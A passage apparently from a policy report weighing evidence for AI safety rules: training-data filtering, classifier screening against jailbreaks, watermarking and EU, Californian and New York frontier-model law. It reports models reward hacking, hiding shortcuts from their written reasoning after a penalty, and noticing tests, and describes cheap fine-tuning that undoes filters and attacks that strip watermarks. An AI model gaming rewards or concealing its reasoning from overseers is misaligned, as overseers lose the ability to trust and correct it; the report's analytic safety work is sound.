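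The filter's effect also lasted longer than the alternatives. Further training could undo earlier safeguards for open-weight models within several hundred steps, and often far fewer. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Further training on harmless text, which companies do routinely when they adapt a model, quickly eroded the leading alternative but not the effect of filtering.

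#### What the filter cost

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the classifier used 0.83 percent of the computing operations needed to train the model. Chip time gives a less flattering figure. The whole filtering job took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

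That is about 19,000 chip-hours if the chips run at a third of their top speed, so filtering occupied the chips for roughly 15 percent as long as training one model would. The gap may arise because the word search runs on ordinary processors while the expensive chips sit idle. Both shares should shrink for larger models, since the filter processes each document once, regardless of the model's size. Developers can also reuse the filtered data.

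Filtering also leaves less text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues made up for this by training the models twice on a little of the remaining text, with no visible harm. Losing 8 percent might matter more to a frontier developer that is running short of good text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) deals with filters for quality, not safety, but its main finding is that training on unfiltered data can work best when a developer has enough computing power.

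#### What it does not prevent

A filtered model can still use dangerous text that a user or a search tool supplies. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding a second safeguard after pretraining helped, but none of their defences held against every combination of attacks. They also tried teaching the model false information about biological threats, but this did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' test scores.

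#### Anthropic's version

In the same month, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported a similar experiment at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one with a filter and one without. Accuracy on questions about dangerous topics fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Since guessing scores 25 percent, the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond guesswork:

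(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33 percent

The filtered model got about three fewer questions right in every hundred. The unfiltered model contained little of the relevant knowledge to begin with, so this is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that contained a lot. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly, but the mathematics results were noisy. Anthropic described the models only as medium-sized and did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge.

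Chen and colleagues compared six ways of spotting dangerous documents. The method that was most accurate on artificial test documents took too much compute to run on everything, so they tried it as a second check on documents flagged by a less compute-intensive classifier. Models trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than models trained with no filter. A rule that set a minimum accuracy for the classifier but didn't require testing the finished model could have approved a filter that failed to reduce the model's ability to answer those questions.

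#### Tests at other scales

Later published tests have used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance*, but in several sizes, to see how the effect changes with size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering weakened the targeted knowledge more in the larger models, though heavier filtering also reduced general performance more.

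*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to an independent check. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of text, and biologists use them to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 percent as much for other proteins. The 36 percent is an average; one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and performance on some others barely changed.

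Further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for no more than about $80 of computing, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter costs about $50, assuming the attacker already has suitable data and the skill to use it. The filter took about $11,500 of chip time at their assumed rate of $4 an hour. Ten thousand steps was a real advance on earlier safeguards, but that much training costs an attacker little. The check is only partly independent, because the UK AI Security Institute contributed to both projects, although with different researchers.

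O'Brien has since written that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, and worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution. O'Brien thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

Filtering looks better when a company keeps the model on its own servers, where outsiders cannot freely retrain it. Filtering removes some of the dangerous information that a jailbreak could otherwise extract. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could still provide this information to trusted users by giving the model access to a restricted database.

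Some companies already filter their training data. OpenAI wrote that it had removed harmful material, especially on biosecurity, from the training data of an open-weight model it released in 2025. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that public research of this kind is rare because it is expensive, and that companies hide the details of pretraining because of competition and copyright concerns. According to O'Brien and colleagues, no frontier developer had given precise details of what it filtered, how much, or how it judged the result. Voluntary adoption suggests that companies can afford some filtering, but a regulator cannot tell from it how much.

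### Confining dangerous knowledge to removable parts

Filtering works only as well as the classifier that sorts the documents. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98 percent of the dangerous documents, but Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that more than half of what it flagged was harmless. They propose a method that tolerates sorting mistakes better.

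The developer reserves a small share of the model's parameters for the dangerous subject. When the model reads a document labelled dangerous, training changes only the reserved parameters. When it reads one labelled safe, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the model learns to work without them. Documents with no clear label train the whole model. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which removes most of the dangerous knowledge. A dangerous document that was never labelled does less damage than it would under filtering, because it tends to change the part of the model that already deals with its subject.

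Shilov and colleagues tested their method on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. For a given level of general performance, the method removed more biology than filtering did. Training needed about 6 percent more computing to reach the same general performance. Restoring the removed knowledge took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 85 to 92 million for two versions of filtering and 13 million for a well-known method that tries to erase knowledge after training. The model was less than a twentieth the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, and all of biology is easier to label than the small part of it that is dangerous.

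Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a later version, developed with the company AE Studio. It adds a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language that stands in for specialised code. Each module can be on or off, so one training run yields 16 (2⁴) versions of the model, which would take 16 training runs with filtering. The researchers trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At every size, the modules removed knowledge as effectively as filtering did, without lowering general performance.

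This could reduce the drawback of safer training that matters most to legitimate users, the loss of useful knowledge. A vetted laboratory could have the virology module while the public does not, whereas a filtered model lacks that knowledge for everyone. However, the developer still holds the complete model, which somebody could steal or release by mistake.

Anthropic has not used these modules in any of its Claude models and says it may never do so. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with real tasks. Some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate. Researchers at Anthropic took part in both experiments, so neither is an independent replication of the other.

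### How screening became cheaper

A company can screen conversations with a separate classifier that checks what users ask and what the model answers, and stops exchanges that look dangerous. Screening does not change how the company trains its main model, but it is the clearest case in AI of a safety measure's overhead falling fast. Anthropic calls its versions constitutional classifiers because it trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written account of what is and isn't allowed.

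*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent in Anthropic's tests. The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model and raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

The evidence for the classifiers' strength and for their limited drawbacks came partly from different systems. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), human testers spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing. A version that reduced both problems showed similar strength only in automated tests. A regulator would want effectiveness and drawbacks measured on the same system, as California's board did when it tested exhaust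 devices.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation their classifiers need over three steps. They first replaced separate checks on questions and answers with one classifier that reads both together, which made the system stronger but increased the computation. To reduce it, they put a smaller classifier in front, so that only about a tenth of the traffic reached the larger one. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes as it writes. They calculate that, on an example model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

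| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Requests refused | High-risk weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

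If the first generation added 23.7 percent to the cost of running a model, 3.5 percent of that is an increase of about 0.8 percent, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1 percent. Part of the saving came from ordinary progress, since updating the larger classifier alone cut its cost to a third.

When Cunningham and colleagues measured both generations of classifiers on live traffic, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073 to 0.050 percent. Two intermediate systems refused even fewer requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes an 87 percent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but this overstates the improvement because the older figure comes from a different sample and a different classifier setting.

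The evidence that the newer system is stronger is also limited, because testers found so few weaknesses. At the combined rate for the small and larger classifiers, testers would find 1.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, so finding one hardly suggests an improvement. At the first generation's rate, they would find 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. No tester found a method that worked on all eight target questions, but expert testers outside the programme had found such methods for the previous system, with substantial effort.

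The figures for added computing are firmer. A regulator estimating the burden of a rule in January 2025 would have expected about 24 percent more computing, but a year later the figure was about 1 percent. Harrington and colleagues found that unexpected innovation had led to similar overestimates of the cost of environmental rules. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the research group FAR.AI all tested versions of the newer system's defences, but the figures for computing and refusals are Anthropic's own. The method cannot protect an open-weight model, because anyone who runs a copy can leave the classifier out.

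### Why there is less proof about a model's own aims

Researchers can test a method for preventing misuse by writing questions with known answers and counting how many the model gets right, or by paying people to attack the model. They can't test a model's aims as directly, because a model that behaves well may have safe aims or may have recognized that it is being tested. OpenAI has observed its models reasoning more often about oversight and feedback in safety tests, ability tests and games, and warns that this reasoning may not stay visible.

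Nobody has tested filtering on this problem either. Chen and colleagues suggested removing documents that describe how an AI could deceive people or sabotage their work, but had not tried it.

The problems that safer training is meant to fix can also be hard to reproduce. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for good results, but the model may learn to earn the reward by a shortcut, such as satisfying an automatic check without doing the work. This is called reward hacking. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models which learned such shortcuts went on to misbehave in other ways, and that several changes to training prevented this. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to repeat the study with open models and tools. The models consistently learned shortcuts, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in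 some tests. Outsiders cannot measure how well a remedy works until they can reliably produce the problem.

Surprisingly, when that attempt used one common training setting, the models took shortcuts while their written reasoning described an honest effort at the task.

### A practice to avoid: penalising written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. The model could then avoid the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut, whether or not it took one.

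According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in the LessWrong forum thread *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words connected with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end. Someone who relied on the reasoning to catch cheating would have missed these shortcuts.

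In a similar Google run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause of the change in the other run. However, this evidence comes from one company and one small run that was not used for any released model.

This finding supports a prohibition, which needs different evidence from a rule requiring a device. The regulator has to know that the practice does harm and that companies can manage without it. Companies appear able to manage without it, since Google says it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and it still produced a frontier model. But giving up the practice has a drawback. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, reports that light pressure of this kind can make models both more capable and better behaved.

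Google's penalty was an accident, so a ban on deliberate penalties would not have covered it. To enforce a rule, an inspector would need a log of what each grader could read during training, and companies would have to check those logs themselves to catch mistakes early.

### What a regulator would still have to ask

Of these methods, only the classifiers have been measured on a frontier company's live traffic, in a trial where Anthropic scored conversations alongside its normal service. For the other methods, there is a larger gap between what the experiments tested and what a rule would require.

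| Method and source | What researchers showed | Largest scale | Measured cost | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering text (O'Brien and colleagues) | Chance-level scores on the harder biology test, lasting up to 10,000 steps of further training | 6.9 billion parameters | 0.83% of training operations, 8–9% of documents | Does general ability hold up in a frontier model that needs more text? |
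| Filtering text (Chen and colleagues) | A third less dangerous knowledge beyond guesswork | Undisclosed | No significant loss on most tests; computing cost not given | How big was the model, and does the knowledge stay out? |
| Filtering proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | Weaker predictions for viral proteins, reversible for about $80 | 3 billion parameters | Almost no loss on other proteins | Which viruses does the filter really cover? |
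| Reserved parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | Better removal than filtering when labels are unreliable | 254 million parameters | About 6% more computing | Does it work on a narrow subject in a large model? |
| Removable modules (Anthropic and AE Studio) | Removal as good as filtering, with 16 versions from one run | 5 billion parameters | No loss of general performance seen | Does it hold for real tasks, and who guards the complete model? |
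| Screening (Cunningham and colleagues) | One high-risk weakness in 198,000 attempts | Live traffic of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 1% more computing, 0.05% of requests refused | Can other developers match the cost? |
| Leaving reasoning unpenalised (Google) | With a penalty, unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11.2% to 36.4% | One small training run | Loss of a training signal, not measured | Do other companies' models react the same way? |

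The cost column gives filtering as a percentage of training costs and screening as a percentage of running costs, so the two figures can't be compared directly. A developer pays for filtering once, before training, but pays for screening every time somebody uses the model. For a popular model, 1 percent of running costs could come to more money than a much larger percentage of training costs. A regulator comparing the two would need the figures in dollars and the number of requests the company expects to serve.

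## Marking AI-generated content

Like Anthropic with its classifiers, Google tested a safeguard on live traffic, in this case a text watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in its chatbot's wording. Google published the results in October 2024. Less than two years later, a European code of practice instructed developers to watermark most of the text their systems generate. Few AI rules have followed a working tool so soon, although legislators had already passed the general duty to mark AI-generated content before Google published its results.

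### How a text watermark works

A language model gives each possible next token a probability and then draws one at random. A watermark changes the source of the randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". The watermark uses a secret key and the preceding few words, instead of a random number, to choose between them. Anyone with the key can later check whether the words match the choices that key would produce.

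Google's method, SynthID-Text, works like a knockout tournament. In a simplified version with one round, software combines the key with the last four tokens to give every word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1. The scores look random and change whenever the preceding words change. The software then draws two candidate words according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or picks one at random if they tie.

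Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50 percent chance. Half the time both draws produce the same word, which scores 1 half the time. Otherwise the draws differ, and the winner scores 1 unless both words score 0, which happens a quarter of the time. The chance that the chosen word scores 1 is therefore

0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625

Over many sentences, each word still appears half the time, because both words are equally likely to score 1. But 62.5 percent of the chosen words score 1, compared with 50 percent in text written without the key.

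To test a passage, a detector recalculates the scores and counts how many are 1. It needs the key but not the model. Over 200 such choices, watermarked text would contain about 125 ones and other text about 100. Other text would reach 125 by chance in only about one in 4,000 passages. Over 20 choices, watermarked text would average 12.5 ones, but about 13 percent of other passages would contain 13 or more, so the test is much less reliable on short passages.

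The full method usually has 30 rounds, each with separate scores, which gives more evidence per word, although the later rounds add less. Extra rounds don't help when the model has no real choice of next word, as after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Computer code and lightly corrected human writing carry weaker marks because they also leave the model little choice.

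### Marks in images and files

An image watermark is a pattern of small pixel changes that people cannot see but trained software can detect. Because the pattern covers the whole picture, it can survive some cropping and compression.

Signed metadata is a note attached to a file. The main open standard is C2PA (named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity). Camera manufacturers and photo-editing software use it too. The software that makes the file calculates a short code from its contents and signs the code with a private key. Anyone can verify the signature, and if somebody alters the file, the code no longer matches. The signature is hard to forge, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it. A watermark is less likely to be lost by accident, but checking for one gives only a probability and often requires the developer's own detector.

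### What Google demonstrated

In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) sent a random share of queries to a watermarked version of Google's Gemini and an equal number to an unmarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by 0.01 and 0.02 percent, and neither difference was statistically significant. Thumbs ratings are a crude measure of quality, but raters who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side also found no significant difference in correctness, helpfulness or three other qualities.

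On a model of about 7 billion parameters, the watermark added 0.57 percent to the time needed to generate each token. The percentage would be smaller for a larger model, because the watermark's computation does not grow with the model's size. However, the watermark made the model's answers to the same question somewhat less varied.

The live test measured only quality, so Dathathri and colleagues tested detection separately, on open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. They set the detector to wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked texts. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 essays by honest students would wrongly flag about 100. They also note that more advanced models tend to vary less in their choice of the next word, which leaves less room for a watermark. Results from small models may therefore overstate how well the method works on a frontier model, and the watermark could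 weaken as models improve.

The demonstration did not persuade every developer to add a watermark. OpenAI dropped its plans for one after a company survey found that almost 30 percent of ChatGPT users would use it less if its text were watermarked, according to Search Engine Journal. Watermarking took little computing, but a company that was alone in marking its text risked losing customers to rivals. A rule that covers every large developer removes much of that risk, which a better watermark could not do.

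### How well the marks survive

Anthropic expects its text watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. A user can easily automate the rewrite with another model that does not watermark its output. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, points out that rewriting may make the text worse, because the user does not know which words carry the watermark and has to change many of them.

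Independent tests have found weaknesses too. Han and colleagues, in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025), found that paraphrasing a text, or translating it into another language and back, made the watermark much harder to detect. For images, Kassis and Hengartner built an attack called *UnMarker* (2025) that needs no access to the detector. After the attack, none of the watermarks they tested was detected more than 43 percent of the time.

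Someone could also copy a model's watermark onto text the model did not write, which is called spoofing. This could be worse than removing a watermark, because the copied watermark would look like technical proof of a false accusation.

### The European duty and its code

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, required people to disclose deepfakes but did not require machine-readable marks. Negotiators later added that duty in Article 50(2), which requires developers to ensure that their systems' audio, images, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable" as AI-generated. A second sentence requires the technical solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The feasibility clause therefore limits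 how good the mark has to be without making marking optional.

Recital 133, one of the recitals that explain the Act's purposes, lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proof of origin, logging and fingerprints as possible techniques. Legislators evidently knew that such tools existed, but the list does not show that a particular test persuaded them. The dates make that less likely for text, because the European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) announced the text watermark and seven months before the full results appeared.

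The evidence is better for the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which sets out how to comply. Independent experts wrote it with the help of working groups that included developers of marking tools, and they considered studies commissioned by the Commission's AI Office. Its requirements depend closely on how mature each technique is:

| Technique | Status in the code | Reason |
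|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Compulsory where the file format can carry it | Shared standards already exist |
| Watermark | Compulsory, except in very short text | Metadata alone is not robust enough |
| Fingerprinting or logging (keeping a record of outputs to compare later) | Optional, and not enough alone | Privacy, cost and difficulty at large scale |
| Forensic detection (recognising AI content that has no mark) | Optional | Not yet mature enough |

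Most content needs both metadata and a watermark, but plain text needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata. According to Mondaq, an earlier draft let companies rely on fingerprinting or logging where neither metadata nor a watermark was reliable, for example in text. The final version requires a watermark in plain text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that the drafters had discussed this threshold with major providers (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Critics had argued that influencing a model's word choice must make its writing worse. She replied that quality suffers only in very short texts.

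Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission explains that companies that sign can rely on it to show that they comply, while others must justify their own methods to the authorities in each country. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate on 8 and 9 July 2026, according to Reed Smith. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the part on marking.

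The duty to mark AI-generated content took effect on 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It delayed some other AI Act duties for longer. Companies that fail to mark their output risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

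Anthropic complied with the European rule by adopting a version of SynthID-Text, a tested watermarking method published by its competitor Google. Anthropic had no durable way to limit watermarking by region, so it applied the watermark worldwide, and users outside Europe also receive watermarked text.

#### Specific about methods, vague about results

The code lists changes that a mark should survive as far as possible, including compression, cropping, paraphrasing, repeated translation, and printing and scanning. But it sets no maximum error rate, and no recognised benchmark exists. Until one does, companies test their marks against internal benchmarks and report the results. The fire-safe cigarette rule, by contrast, specified both the test and the result needed to pass it.

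The lack of a shared test also weakens the code's equivalence clause. A company may replace the required combination of techniques with an alternative, even a single technique, if it proves that the alternative works at least as well. The regulator has to judge that proof from the company's own figures.

Signed metadata is the only marking method with an established standard, so someone checking a picture that looks unmarked might have to try every developer's watermark detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to provide a solution, such as a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use.

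### China and California

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and hidden labels in file metadata. A mandatory national standard sets details such as the minimum text size for labels on images. Platforms must check the metadata and tell users when a post is, or may be, AI-generated. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

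California's AI Transparency Act, signed in September 2024, covers images, video and audio but not text. Developers whose systems have more than a million monthly users must provide a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in the content. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. A 2025 amendment delayed the start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from 2027 and for camera makers from 2028.

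California passed its law a month before Google published its test, and the law left out text. The European drafters wrote their details after the test and included text. This difference fits the idea that the demonstration mattered. But China completed its measures five months after the test and did not require watermarks, so a working tool did not lead every government to the same rule.

### What the feasibility clause allows

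In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) defines a technically feasible solution as one that companies can implement with currently available technology. The test is objective, so a company cannot avoid the duty by saying it lacks engineers. The state of the art means a developed technique "accepted as good practice", not research that is still experimental, and companies must keep adapting their marks as the state of the art advances. Because the duty is tied to the state of the art, legislators could pass it before anyone knew how good the marks would be, and it can tighten without another vote. The AI Office will also review the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission.

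The same definitions give companies a defence, because they do not have to use a solution that nobody has developed or put on the market. If a university team published a watermark that survived paraphrasing, developers could wait to use it until somebody had made it usable and the industry had accepted it. This standard is closer to Harold Kennedy's 1953 test than to California's 1960 Act.

Developers also influence what becomes good practice. The code encourages them to improve the state of the art but does not require it, and a company that expects better marks to drive users away has a reason to delay improving them. Suppliers of marking tools have an incentive to improve marks quickly, just as the makers of catalytic converters had an incentive to improve their products.

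### Whether a removable mark is worth having

The code gives fraud, impersonation and misinformation as reasons for marking, but the people responsible for these have the strongest motive to remove a mark. SynthID-Text changes only how software picks words from the model's probabilities, so they can also run an open-weight model with the watermark switched off. Readers might then trust a fake more because it has no mark.

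The reply to the objection that marks can be removed is that most people who post AI-generated content will not bother to remove them. Suppose half of 1,000 images are AI-generated and 80 percent of those carry a detectable mark. That leaves 100 unmarked AI images and 500 genuine ones, so an unmarked image has a 17 percent chance of being AI-generated, down from 50 percent. Now suppose the AI images are deliberate fakes, and their makers strip the marks from 90 percent of them. Then 450 of the 950 unmarked images, or 47 percent, are fakes, and a reader learns almost nothing from the absence of a mark.

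Partial marking is therefore much more useful for labelling ordinary content than for exposing fraud. A mark also doesn't prove that AI wrote the content. Anthropic's watermark shows that Claude probably processed a text, but not whether Claude wrote it or heavily edited it. A translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original, although the Commission's guidelines exempt translations from the marking duty.

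Most readers cannot yet check text for the mark. The code lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because the results can be misleading. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the company's text detector as a private preview for such groups and selected businesses. Anyone can use a free tool to check a file for Claude's signed metadata, but someone who wants to know whether Claude wrote an email has to ask an expert with access to the detector.

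## Rules for frontier models: "state of the art" duties and missing standards

Europe's watermarking code specifies which techniques developers should use. The rules are much less specific for catastrophic risks, such as a frontier model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. As of late 2026, these rules mostly require developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan. They are management-based rules, the type that depends least on demonstrations.

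### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to do this. Developers may comply by other means, and the European Commission could start enforcing the duties on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

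The safety code defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of such models accept as best at the time. It defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", so a university's new method could raise the standard before any company had adopted it. The Commission's watermarking guidelines use "state of the art" more narrowly, for techniques already accepted as good practice.

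However, the code applies this standard mainly to how developers assess a model. They must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to draw out a model's full abilities, to stop it from hiding them, and to test whether safeguards withstand attack. The safeguards need only be "appropriate", which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something newer.

Samwald and colleagues list eight kinds of safeguard as examples. They include filtering training data, screening a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse some requests, and opening access in stages. The rest are safety tools for other companies, quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, ways to identify and monitor AI agents, and emerging methods such as making a model's reasoning more transparent. The code gives screening and quantitative guarantees the same status, although researchers have measured the benefits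 and drawbacks of screening, while quantitative guarantees for frontier models are still a research goal. Its example of filtering concerns data that might give a model bad tendencies, but the published experiments tested filtering out dangerous knowledge.

The code is far more exact about preventing theft. Developers must encrypt the parameters of unreleased models with at least 256-bit security and review who has access to them at least every six months. At a minimum, they must plan for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A developer can replace most of the listed security measures with others that achieve the same objective, so this part works like a design standard with an equivalence clause.

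Other industries had used encryption and access controls for decades, so the drafters could borrow proven methods, much as the EPA borrowed evidence from power-station boilers. This fits the idea that demonstrations make specific rules possible. But developers also lose money if somebody steals a model, so they had less reason to resist specific rules about theft than specific rules about safety.

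#### Who decides what the state of the art is

Under one of the code's recitals, if a developer shows that another method is at least as safe and more efficient, that method should be recognised as advancing the state of the art and considered for wider adoption. The recital sets no procedure or deadline for this.

In *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out that neither the Act nor the code explains how to decide which measures qualify as state of the art or how to settle competing claims. They propose three criteria: a measure must be available, meaning technically feasible for developers to adopt; its burden must be proportionate to what it achieves; and independent experts must be able to verify the claims made for it.

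These criteria resemble the tests courts apply to pollution controls, but the proposed procedure is more open. Anyone could submit evidence to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and a panel of scientists would help assess it. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that the office should keep a register of state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. A register would give companies and courts a fixed text to refer to in disputes. Without one, a developer and a regulator can each name a different method as the state of the art, and the developer usually has more evidence about its own models.

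### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these companies to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they set danger thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased models. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days.

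The law doesn't require any specific safeguard or set a limit on risk. An official can check whether the framework is on the company's website and whether it covers the ten required topics. Checking whether the company follows the framework is harder and depends on what the company wrote, because a promise to "consider" a safeguard is easier to keep than a promise to use one. Companies must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

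The broader principle appears only in the legislature's findings in *California SB 53* (2025), which say that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, much of the law requires practices that the big companies already claimed to follow, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. California therefore did wait for working examples of a kind, but they were safety plans.

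Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with SB 53. Her complaint led to disclosure duties, which were easier to define, rather than exact technical duties.

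The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations. New York's financial regulator can also issue rules to carry out the Act, a power that California did not give its own agency. This power matters more for technical demonstrations than the deadline or the fines, because if researchers showed that a safeguard worked, the regulator might be able to write it into a rule without another vote in the legislature. But any rule has to implement the Act, which is mostly about transparency, so the power is limited.

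Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire for New York's new AI oversight office in September 2026, and said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for shutting a model down (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, the office opened registration for large developers, and the state's attorney general created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

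### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also mentions protections against models gaining unintended access to other systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

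Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. Until the standards exist, auditors can check whether a company follows its own procedures but have no common standard to compare those procedures with. The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Whether that would change how anyone trains a model depends largely on the January standards.

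| Rule | Principle | What somebody can check | Is a safety method named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Keep systemic risks "acceptable" with "appropriate" safeguards | Reports and deadlines, outside evaluations, security measures | Only as examples, except for security |
| SB 53 | "Due care", in the findings | Publication, yearly review, regular risk summaries, false statements | No |
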